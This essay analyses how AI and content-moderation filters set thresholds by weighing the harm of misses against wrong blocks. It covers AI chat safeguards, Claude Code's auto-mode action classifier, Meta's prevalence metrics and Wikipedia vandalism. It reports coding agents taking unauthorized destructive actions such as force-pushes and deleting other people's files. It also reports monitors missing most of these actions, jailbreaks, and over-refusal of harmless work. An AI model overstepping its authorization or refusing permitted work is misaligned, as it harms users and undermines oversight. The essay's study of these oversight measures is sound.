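The zero false positives are weak evidence that the true rate is low. An overall accuracy of 96.2% implies that only about 27% of the prompts were harmless. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and finding no false positives among them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Real conversations about building nuclear weapons are very rare, so at a rate anywhere near 4%, almost every flag would be wrong.

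When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations in real traffic that were only about those events. Anthropic then used hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together, and it correctly identified them as harmless discussions of current affairs. A single conversation about warheads may not give a reviewer enough context, but many similar ones in the same week point to a news story. This second stage is more precise because it reviews more conversations, while the one in Constitutional Classifiers++ uses a larger model.

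A review that looks for patterns of misuse has to wait until several flags have accumulated. That delay is acceptable for a system that monitors a share of traffic, but a filter has to decide before the user reads the answer. A later review can uncover a pattern of misuse, but it can't undo answers users have already read. Anthropic uses both filters and later review for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. It keeps all traffic to the model for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives.

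### Harm that stays with the reader

A user who has read working instructions for a weapon can save them, follow them or pass them on, and the developer can't take them back. In the formula M = h × r × T + L, the answer is read only once, but L, the harm that remains afterward, can be enormous. If an insulting answer does 20 units of harm and the weapon instructions do 20,000, the threshold is 0.048 for the insult and 0.00005 for the instructions. Severity and lasting harm alone can therefore justify a low threshold for a chat answer.

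Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that Anthropic caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biological research.

Anthropic reasoned similarly when it released Fable 5. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the same approach to cybersecurity as a "safety margin", meaning that the company set its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless. Neither document gives a number for the harm of a miss or for the resulting threshold. Very low thresholds are hard to verify, so deciding which kinds of request fall inside the margin is more practical.

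L should include only the harm that the answer adds to what the user could do without it. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks starts with how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If it takes them no further, the assessment ends. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The lasting harm of a miss can therefore shrink as public tools improve, even if the model's answer stays the same.

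Jailbreaks can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attack methods on graduate-level science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Instructions with that many mistakes are less useful to an attacker, although other methods may reduce accuracy less.

The weakness that caused a miss can also persist. A jailbreak works until the developer fixes it, and anyone who learns of it can use it, so one undetected method can produce thousands of misses. Anthropic's scale accounts for this by scoring how many tasks a jailbreak works on and how easily others can find it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that bugs in the surrounding system can work as jailbreaks even when the classifier is perfect. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports a gap in filtering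 that lasted 11 months. A classifier's per-request error rate doesn't include chats from such a gap, because the classifier never scored them.

### Over-refusal and thresholds by subject

Low thresholds make models refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure can't be compared directly with Constitutional Classifiers++'s rate of 0.05% of requests, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's filters cover more subjects. The filters affected some subjects more than others, triggering on most biology and chemistry requests. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who found that the model rejected "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post" if they had any connection with cybersecurity. A wrong refusal can do lasting harm if it leaves a defender with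 an unfixed flaw.

Anthropic reduced the harm of each false positive, K, by sending flagged requests to an older, weaker Claude model instead of refusing them. If the weaker model's answer is nearly as good, K might be 0.1 instead of 1, and with M = 20 the threshold falls from 0.048 to about 0.005. K stays high for professional biology, where Fable 5's extra ability matters most. The switch can also disrupt long tasks. *Access versus catastrophe* (Constantin, 2026) includes users' descriptions of sessions that stopped partway through.

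In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Much of the earlier over-refusal therefore came from overly broad rules. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" caught dangerous requests but published no miss rate, so it may let through some harmful requests that the old one caught.

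An episode in June 2026 led to more over-refusal. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic found in tests that weaker models could do the same, so the miss gave attackers almost nothing new. The US government nevertheless put export controls on the model after learning of the report, and Anthropic suspended it for all users from June 12 until July 1. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. The government's response made the miss very damaging to Anthropic, and that damage belongs in M along with the harm to the public. Users still bear much of the burden of the false positives.

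A single threshold for all subjects would be wrong for most of them. Suppose M is 20,000 for dangerous pathogens. A general threshold of 0.048 would pass a pathogen request with a 1% chance of being harmful, even though the expected loss from passing it is 200. A general threshold of 0.00005 would block everyday questions unless they were almost certainly harmless.

Biology is still too broad a category, since it covers both a patient's blood test and work on a virus. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. Its classifiers are meant to block all requests in the most dangerous group, such as writing ransomware, and for now all those in the high-risk group, such as penetration testing. They allow many low-risk requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin, and they aren't meant to block harmless work such as debugging. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source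 code, which defenders usually have, but its classifiers block the same search in compiled programs because attackers more often work without the source.

A question about a virus is less likely to be harmful if it comes from a vaccine researcher whose identity Anthropic has checked, and blocking it prevents more useful work. Anthropic therefore gives verified researchers access to models with looser biology filters.

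## Approving coding agents' actions that cannot be undone

A harmful chat answer causes harm only when a person acts on it, but a coding agent acts directly on files, servers and databases. Many of its mistakes last only a few minutes. For example, a user can replace a damaged source file with an earlier copy from version control, software that keeps a project's past versions. But if the agent deletes a shared database that has no backup, everyone who used the data loses it permanently.

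Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Since August 2026, new sessions on most subscription plans have started in auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to allow these actions.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of tool calls, which are the agent's requests to run commands or use other tools. Calls that only read information run unchecked. Edits to files inside the project folder also run unchecked, because the user can review and reverse them through version control. The classifier checks everything else. It is a Claude model with written rules against actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The default rules block production deployments (changes to the live system that customers use), mass deletion of cloud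 storage, permanent deletion of files that existed before the session, and force-pushes, which overwrite the history of a shared code repository.

The classifier mainly receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and leaves out the tools' output because attackers can plant instructions there. The classifier may therefore be unable to confirm who owns a job that the agent tries to cancel.

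The filter has two stages. The first gives only a yes or no answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second takes the same input but reasons before deciding.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present at that point, it now keeps working without the blocked action, whereas it used to end the run. A wrong block therefore usually leads to only one retry, which keeps K, the loss from a false positive, small.

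### What the second stage buys

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its own staff, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but exceeded what the user had authorized.

| Error | Test items | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
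| Overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 harmless calls and attempts ten overeager actions. On average, the first stage alone would wrongly block 850 of the calls and miss 0.66 of the actions, while the full pipeline would wrongly block 40 and miss 1.7. The second stage therefore avoids 810 wrong blocks and adds about 1.04 misses. It is worth having if a miss does less harm than about 780 wrong blocks.

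If a wrong block wastes one minute, 780 of them waste 13 hours. Undoing a stray edit takes far less time than that, so the second stage saves time overall for edits. If a deleted database stops ten people from working for two days, 160 hours are lost, and letting the first stage's block stand would have wasted less time.

The figure of ten overeager actions per 10,000 harmless calls is an assumption, and the break-even point depends heavily on it. With one overeager action, the second stage is worthwhile as long as a miss is no worse than about 7,800 wrong blocks, and with 100 the limit falls to 78. A similar system at OpenAI suggests that ten is a reasonable guess. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, of which an automated reviewer denied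 seven. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test. If all seven denials were correct and it caught the same share in real work, about eight of the 10,000 actions were overeager.

The sample of only 52 actions adds further uncertainty. A miss rate of 17% means nine missed actions, which is consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, since three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure, which may be an average of several runs. The second stage adds five or six misses, so even with the base rate fixed, the break-even point could be between roughly 350 and 1,900 wrong blocks.

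Using the first stage alone for every call would also defeat the purpose of auto mode. At a rate of 8.5%, wrong blocks would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 calls, and Claude Code would go back to asking the user for approval. At 0.4%, that would take about 5,000 calls. A stricter check is practical only if it applies to a small share of actions, which is a reason to reserve it for those that could cause widespread damage.

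### Stricter rules for larger damage

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, it accepted a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the side effects of every version it tried outweighed the benefit.

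Since the classifier usually recognizes a destructive action, a developer can require clearer consent for that kind of action without changing the rules for others. In a system that has no numerical score to adjust, this has the same effect as a lower threshold. Anthropic's settings for auto mode already work this way.

| Action | What allows it in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Reading files or editing most project files | No approval needed |
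| Ordinary commands | The classifier finds no rule against them |
| Destructive actions, such as a force-push | The user names the action and its target |
| Actions on the user's or company's "ask" list | A person approves each one |
| Sending secrets or private data outside | Nothing, so the user has to leave auto mode |

Some users add their own rules. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, who ban commands that delete whole folders. An engineer at Garner Health stops auto mode from approving messages to other people, which nobody can unsend.

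Codex also applies a stricter standard to riskier actions. According to OpenAI, its reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones if the user has authorized them clearly enough. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewer on 84 actions that went beyond the user's stated limits. The reviewer rated 76 of them as poorly authorized. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of the 16 approvals, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

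Yang and colleagues count these approvals as errors, and they are also errors under the cost rule. Even if a miss does only as much harm as a wrong block, the threshold for blocking is only one half, so the rule would block an action that almost certainly exceeds the user's permission.

### An independent test with 81% misses

A stricter standard for dangerous actions helps only if the classifier can tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 128 maintenance requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting outdated files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they could affect, and whether they concerned a test or production system. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 115 (81%) of the 142 actions that went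 beyond what the user had authorized, and blocked 20% of the permitted ones.

Ji and colleagues consider their result compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different actions. They wrote deliberately ambiguous requests and placed forbidden items next to permitted ones, such as two people's jobs with nearly identical names. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, and each was one that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterward. Anthropic's sample therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may also miss more often.

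Part of the gap comes from actions that the classifier never checked. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to project files, and 51 of those edits were unauthorized. Anthropic exempts such edits because version control can reverse them, but some files in this test recorded the state of live systems, so restoring an old copy might not undo the consequences. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did check, it still missed 64 of the 91 unauthorized ones, or 70%.

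Yang and colleagues found a larger cause when they ran the same requests on newer software in November 2026. Claude Code's check missed 54% of the unauthorized actions, Codex's missed 93%, and Alibaba's Qwen Code's missed 80%. For 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions, the rule that made them unauthorized appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. For example, a user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, and the answer key counts other people's files as off limits. A classifier can't apply a rule that is missing from its input, though a careful coworker might have asked before deleting the files.

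When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, misses by Claude Code's check fell from 67% to 8% and wrong blocks from 42% to 2%. (The 67% differs from 54% because the classifier doesn't always give the same result for the same action.) Codex and Qwen Code also improved on both errors, whereas changing a threshold reduces one error by increasing the other. When the rules were stated from the start, the agents attempted no unauthorized actions in 384 runs. However, the added rules came from the answer key, and real users would have to think of them and keep them up to date.

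The results on blast radius are less clear. The miss rate fell from 94% when a request named one item to 78% when it covered a wide range, which suggests that the classifier was more likely to flag broad actions. But Ji and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the mix of tasks, and they found no steady trend for job cancellations alone.

Working on a production system has a clearer effect. Misses fell from 88% on test systems to 75% on production systems, while wrong blocks rose from 9% to 35%. For the mix of actions evaluated, the classifier caught about ten more overeager actions and wrongly blocked 12 more permitted ones, which is worthwhile if a mistake in production is even slightly worse than a wrong block. In ordinary work, with one overeager action per 1,000 calls, the same shift would cause about 1,900 wrong blocks for each additional overeager action caught. Blocking a permitted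 action can also do more harm in production, for example when a failing service needs a restart. A stricter rule for production would therefore do much less harm if the user has told the classifier which services the agent may restart.

### How well people do the same job

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable also depends on the alternative. Before auto mode, Claude Code prompted users to approve each action, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because if one action in 1,000 is overeager, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

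Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers blocked it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands and let 110 through.

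The testers also grew less attentive. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The testers probably did worse than they would on their own projects, because they worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, although they knew someone was evaluating them. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike the ambiguous actions in the test by Ji and colleagues, so the 89% result is weak evidence of how auto mode handles harder cases. The published results don't include how many harmless commands either side blocked, so nobody can calculate the total harm from either method's errors.

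Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each from 0, for a fully reversible change in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

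This comparison may favor auto mode because users choose the mode themselves. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks every call by hand when the agent works on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions even if people and the classifier are equally good at catching them.

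Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The testers' attention declined quickly, so this advice makes most sense if such reviews are rare. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests, which suggests they review occasional, larger decisions more carefully. An "ask" list with only a few irreversible actions would keep the prompts rare, but Anthropic's study didn't test whether people would then catch many more mistakes.

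### Making mistakes easier to undo

Developers can also leave the threshold where it is and reduce the harm of a miss. Suppose deleting a shared database does as much harm as 10,000 wrong blocks, and restoring it from last night's backup reduces that to 500. The break-even point is 780, so the second stage is worth having for such deletions only if there is a backup. The backup doesn't make the classifier more accurate, but it means the mistake lasts hours instead of being permanent. This works only if the agent has no permission to delete the backup and someone notices the deletion while the backup still exists.

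Version control has a similar gap because it can't restore changes that nobody has saved to it. A cleanup command that is harmless in a folder with no unsaved work can permanently delete a day's work in another. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

A sandbox restricts which files an agent can change and whether it can use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer doesn't check actions the sandbox already allows. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, so the reviewer had to judge only the other 720. A sandbox protects everything outside it, but the agent can still damage the project it is working on.

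*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that combines a sandbox with a way to undo each command. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's working environment, runs the command there with the network switched off, and gives a language model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

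In one set of tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that also destroys files it shouldn't touch. On these tasks, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code cut the share that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. On a broader set of tasks, the share fell only from 14.8% to 10.0%. The agent and the classifier both ran on models from companies other than Anthropic, so these figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic supplies it.

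Caper also makes the exact threshold less important, because reporting a command's actual effects to the model leaves few doubtful cases. The same model blocked 62% of harmless commands when it had to predict their effects from the files involved, but 1% when it received the report. Harm was low in both cases. Caper adds about half a second to each approved command.

Restoring a snapshot can't recall anything that has left the sandbox, such as an email or a password sent to a stranger. Caper avoids this problem by cutting off network access, which many real tasks need. A company can cancel a leaked password to limit how long the error lasts, but it can't do the same for leaked source code or customer records. Almost all the protection against data leaks therefore has to come from the check before the action, and the second stage raises the share of leaks that get past that check from 1.8%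 to 5.7% in Anthropic's synthetic test.

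## Social media posts measured by how often they are seen

A harmful post on a social network does more damage the more people see it, and the platform can count its views. Large platforms have therefore for years measured the harmful posts they miss by number of views. In 2025, Meta raised its thresholds for removing posts and published figures on what happened afterward.

### Prevalence

Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that go to content violating the platform's rules. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the company counts views instead of posts because one violating post may get a million views and another none.

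Suppose users submit 100 violating posts in a day on a platform with a million views in total. Each of two filters removes some of the posts before anyone sees them and misses the rest.

| | Violating posts missed | Views of each missed post | Share of violating posts missed | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 10 | 50 | 10% | 0.05% |
| Filter B | 2 | 1,000 | 2% | 0.20% |

Filter B misses a fifth as many posts, but users see violating content four times as often.

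A missed post that gets r views a day and stays up for T days adds r × T views, so prevalence already combines reads and duration. It also includes views of posts that the platform removed late. In *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?*, Schultz (2018), then Facebook's head of analytics, argues against using removal time alone, because hate speech that gets a million views in ten minutes is far worse than hate speech that gets ten views in 30 minutes. He defines total impact as views times the impact of each view, which is h × r × T in the formula for M, without the lasting harm L. He adds that nobody can numerically compare the impact of different harms, such as hate speech and graphic violence, so Facebook ranks them by priority.

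Because prevalence is a share of total views, it also falls when people view harmless posts more often. If total views doubled in the example but violating posts were still seen 500 times, filter A's prevalence would drop to 0.025%.

YouTube's violative view rate is nearly the same measure. Google's *Transparency Report* defines it as the proportion of views that go to videos breaking YouTube's guidelines, excluding spam. Both companies sample views and have reviewers label what the viewers saw. A platform would need to label about a million randomly chosen views to estimate a prevalence of 0.065% to within 0.005 percentage points. Meta reduces that number by sampling more heavily where violations are more likely.

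Meta measures wrong removals differently, using a metric called *Precision* that counts each removed item once, however many people would have seen it. Suppose a view of a violating post does as much harm as a view of a good post does good. If misses and wrong removals both count by views, the threshold for removal is 50% for any audience size. If misses count by views but a wrong removal always counts as 100 views, the threshold is 50% for a post that would get 100 views and about 1% for a post that would get 10,000. A platform that tuned its filters to these two measures would remove popular posts too readily.

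### Meta's higher thresholds

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta raised the thresholds of its automated systems and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. When a system made too many mistakes, Meta switched it off while working on it. The company also focused its automated searches on illegal content and severe violations, and relied more on user reports for the rest.

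Unlike raising a threshold, waiting for a report moves Meta's check from when a post is published to after someone has seen it, so even a post that Meta eventually removes gets some views.

By the end of the first quarter of 2025, Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. Over the same period, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Most other categories hardly changed. Someone who views 200 posts a day would therefore see roughly one more bullying post every 50 days and one more violent post every 20 days.

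Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that mistakes in the US had fallen by more than 75%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures for precision, which were above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram.

A platform that removes fewer posts also makes fewer wrong removals, so a drop in mistakes does not by itself show better judgment. Suppose Meta used to remove 100 posts with a precision of 85%, the middle of its December 2024 estimate, and now removes 50 with a precision of 91%. Mistakes fall 70%, from 15 to 4.5. Removing half as many posts at the old precision would have cut mistakes by 50%.

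### What else changed

Meta's figures don't isolate the effect of the thresholds, because Meta announced other changes at the same time. According to Tech Policy Press, it dropped some restrictions on speech about topics such as immigration and gender, replaced US fact-checkers with notes written by users, and began recommending political content again. Suppose posts that broke the old rules accounted for ten of every 10,000 views. If the new rules allow posts that accounted for three of those ten, prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.07% even though users see the same posts.

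Violent content on Facebook shows how many explanations one series of figures can have.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of violent content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Increased | Changes to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers label samples |
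| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | World events |

Prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months, but Meta attributes only part of that to its effort to reduce mistakes. The increase in the second quarter of 2025 is the best evidence that the effort let more violent content through, because Meta gives no other cause for it and took extra measures to limit it. But Meta had changed several parts of its enforcement, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the thresholds.

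Labeling had affected the same category before. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes an earlier increase in violent content to better training for the people who label the samples.

Small labeling errors matter because violations are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 sampled views are of violating posts. Reviewers recognize nine of them and wrongly label five harmless views as violating, so they report 14 violations, or 0.14%. If better training cuts the wrong labels from five to two, reported prevalence falls to 0.11% with no change in what users see.

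That drop of 0.03 percentage points is as large as Meta's main success in 2026. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026 because Meta had deployed large language models to find posts its older systems missed. Precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by then, so Meta doesn't seem to have simply removed posts more carelessly. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* supports this explanation, reporting that AI systems caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

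But the measurement changed over the same months. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, announced that Meta had begun using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. If the models that label the samples miss the same violations as the models that remove posts, measured prevalence will be lower than actual prevalence.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses its enforcement classifiers to help choose which posts to sample, but not to label them. A post with a high risk score is more likely to enter the sample, and the calculation then gives it less weight to compensate. This raised the share of violating posts in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11 without tying the estimate to the enforcement thresholds.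 A separate language model labels the posts, and people regularly check its labels. In many categories, Dobi and colleagues found that labeling quality and shifts in topics cause more of the daily variation than sampling error does, so a larger sample alone wouldn't make the figures reliable.

### Threats against politicians

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, disputes that Meta's changes did little harm. It published its report, *Safety Off*, on June 9, 2026 (ASIS International, 2026). The researchers collected nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party, in the six months before and the six months after the changes. They classified the comments with two OpenAI models, which were about 79% accurate when people checked the results. The counts below come from Ynet's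 *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026), and the last column divides them by the total number of comments.

| | Before | After | Growth in number | Growth as a share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | Over 30,000 | 4.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | None |
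| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | 2.5 times | |

Much of the increase in abuse therefore came from the larger number of comments. Bullying grew at the same rate as comments overall, while threats and hate grew faster and made up a larger share. If the models wrongly flagged the same share of harmless comments in both periods, those errors would not explain the increase in their share. However, the study has no comparison group, and the first period included a presidential election, while the second included a new president's first months in office.

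The number of threats matters more to the politicians than the share of comments that are threats. Someone who receives four times as many threats is no safer for also receiving more harmless comments. Meta's decision to recommend more political content probably added to the number of comments, but it is separate from Meta's thresholds.

Meta questioned the report's conclusions and said the prevalence of hate speech in its own data was stable throughout 2025. Both findings can be correct. If each of the 30,000 hateful comments got 1,000 views and Facebook had ten trillion views in those six months, the comments would account for 0.0003% of views. That is far too little to change a figure that Meta reports to the nearest 0.01%. The comments may not count at all, because Meta's definition of a view lists posts, photos and videos but doesn't mention comments.

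An earlier dispute was about what counts as a violation. ADL, a US organization that fights antisemitism, collected 337,763 comments from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress in early 2025 and criticized Meta for the abuse it found. JNS reports that Meta said its earlier rules would also have allowed all but one of the examples cited. If so, prevalence would have left out nearly all of those examples both before and after the rule change, however much they upset the people who received them.

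### Severe harm to a few people

An average over views also misses harm to people who aren't among the viewers. Schultz gives the example of a man who posts a naked picture of a woman to punish her for leaving him. If 50 people see it, prevalence counts 50 views of nudity, as it would for any other naked picture with 50 viewers. Most of the harm falls on the woman, and it may be worse if the viewers are her colleagues. Facebook moves such a post up its removal queue based on severity, not views. Prevalence also excludes private messages, where a threat may have only one reader.

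Dobi and colleagues suggest also measuring user reach, the share of a day's users who saw at least one violating item. A thousand violating views could mean that 1,000 users saw one item each or that ten users saw 100 each. Prevalence is the same in both cases, but reach is 100 times larger in the first. Reach alone would make the second case look less serious, so a platform would also need to measure violating views per affected user. Neither measure would reflect the harm to the woman in the picture.

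### Reviewing posts in order of expected views

Platforms also use views to decide which doubtful posts people should review first. Gocmen and colleagues describe three ways of ordering the queue. LinkedIn has ranked posts by their probability of violating the rules. Meta has multiplied that probability by the post's most recent views. The third method multiplies it by the views the post is still expected to get. *QUEST* (2021), a simulator of Facebook's review queues, was built partly with such forecasts in mind. Each method can put a different post first.

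| Post | Probability of violation | Views yesterday | Expected future views | Probability × yesterday's views | Probability × future views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 100 | 200 | 90 | 180 |
| B | 0.3 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 300 |
| C | 0.1 | 500 | 20,000 | 50 | 2,000 |

Post C leads the last ranking, but its 20,000 expected views could come from a 2% chance of a million views. Waiting to see whether a post spreads can be worthwhile, so Gocmen and colleagues cap the future views before averaging them, then add the post's most recent views. With a cap of 5,000, the 2% chance contributes only 100 expected views, so post C scores 0.1 × (500 + 100) = 60. If post B's forecast is certain, post B scores 900 and goes first.

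In a simulation with YouTube view histories, this method prevented the same number of violating views as the two existing methods that use views, with 11% to 20% fewer reviews. The simulation assigned violation probabilities at random, so a video's popularity was unrelated to its chance of breaking the rules, which may not be true of real posts. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* describes misinformation classifiers that rely on how fast and in what pattern people reshare a post. For such posts, the probability of a violation and the number of views are likely to rise together.

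In line with the cost rule, these methods use views to allocate reviewers' time, not to set the threshold for removal.

Ranking by views alone would leave severe posts with small audiences at the bottom of the queue. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), a later version of Lykouris and Weng's paper, describes a score used at Meta that reduces this problem. The score adds a constant to a post's predicted future views and multiplies the sum by severity. If the constant is 100, a post with ten expected views and a severity of 50 scores 5,500, while one with 5,000 expected views and a severity of 1 scores 5,100. Without the constant, the scores would be 500 and 5,000, and the severe post would rank below the other.

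## Wikipedia vandalism, fast repair and permanent copies

Wikipedia seems to contradict the idea that text with many readers needs a stricter filter. In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) recorded about 104 million article views and 280,000 edits a day on English Wikipedia, or roughly 370 views per edit. Almost anyone can change a page, and readers see the change at once. Yet the operators of ClueBot NG, a bot that removes vandalism, set its threshold so high that it leaves more than half of the vandalism in place.

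That threshold can still be right under the cost rule, because people usually repair what the bot misses before many readers see it.

### Counting views of damaged pages

Wikipedia had no record of how often people viewed each article in earlier years, so Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated it. They started from an article's daily views in April 2007 and adjusted for the growth in Wikipedia's total traffic and in the number of articles sharing that traffic:

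past views = 2007 views × (past traffic / 2007 traffic) × (2007 articles / past articles).

By this formula, an article with 1,000 views a day in April 2007 had 298 a day in June 2004, when Wikipedia had 5% of the later traffic but 16% as many articles. The method assumes that each article's relative popularity stayed fairly stable.

The researchers counted a version of a page as damaged if a later editor restored an earlier version exactly and left a comment that mentioned vandalism or came from an anti-vandalism tool. Three people checked this method on 676 versions that editors had undone. It found 62% of the damaged versions, and 77% of the versions it labeled as damaged were labeled correctly. Correcting for both the missed damage and the false labels would raise the number of damaged versions by about a quarter.

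From September 2002 to October 2006, readers viewed Wikipedia articles about 51 billion times, and 188 million of those views, or 0.37%, were of damaged pages. In the final month of that period, the share was 0.67%. This measure is nearly the same as prevalence on social media.

| Views before repair | Share of damage incidents |
|---|---|
| One at most | 42% |
| More than 100 | 11% |
| More than 1,000 | 0.75% |
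| More than 10,000 | 0.06% |

Incidents averaged about 90 views, far more than a typical incident got, because a few lasted much longer than the rest. The 89% of incidents with 100 views or fewer account for at most 100 million damaged views, so the other 11% account for at least 47% of the total.

A popular page doesn't necessarily get faster repairs. In early 2006 someone deleted all the text of the article "Message", and it stayed blank for 35 hours, during which it was viewed 120,000 times. Editors changed the article only about once every 19 days, and Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people view an article and how often they edit it. Therefore, in the formula for M, r can be high without T being short.

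### Why the bot's threshold is so high

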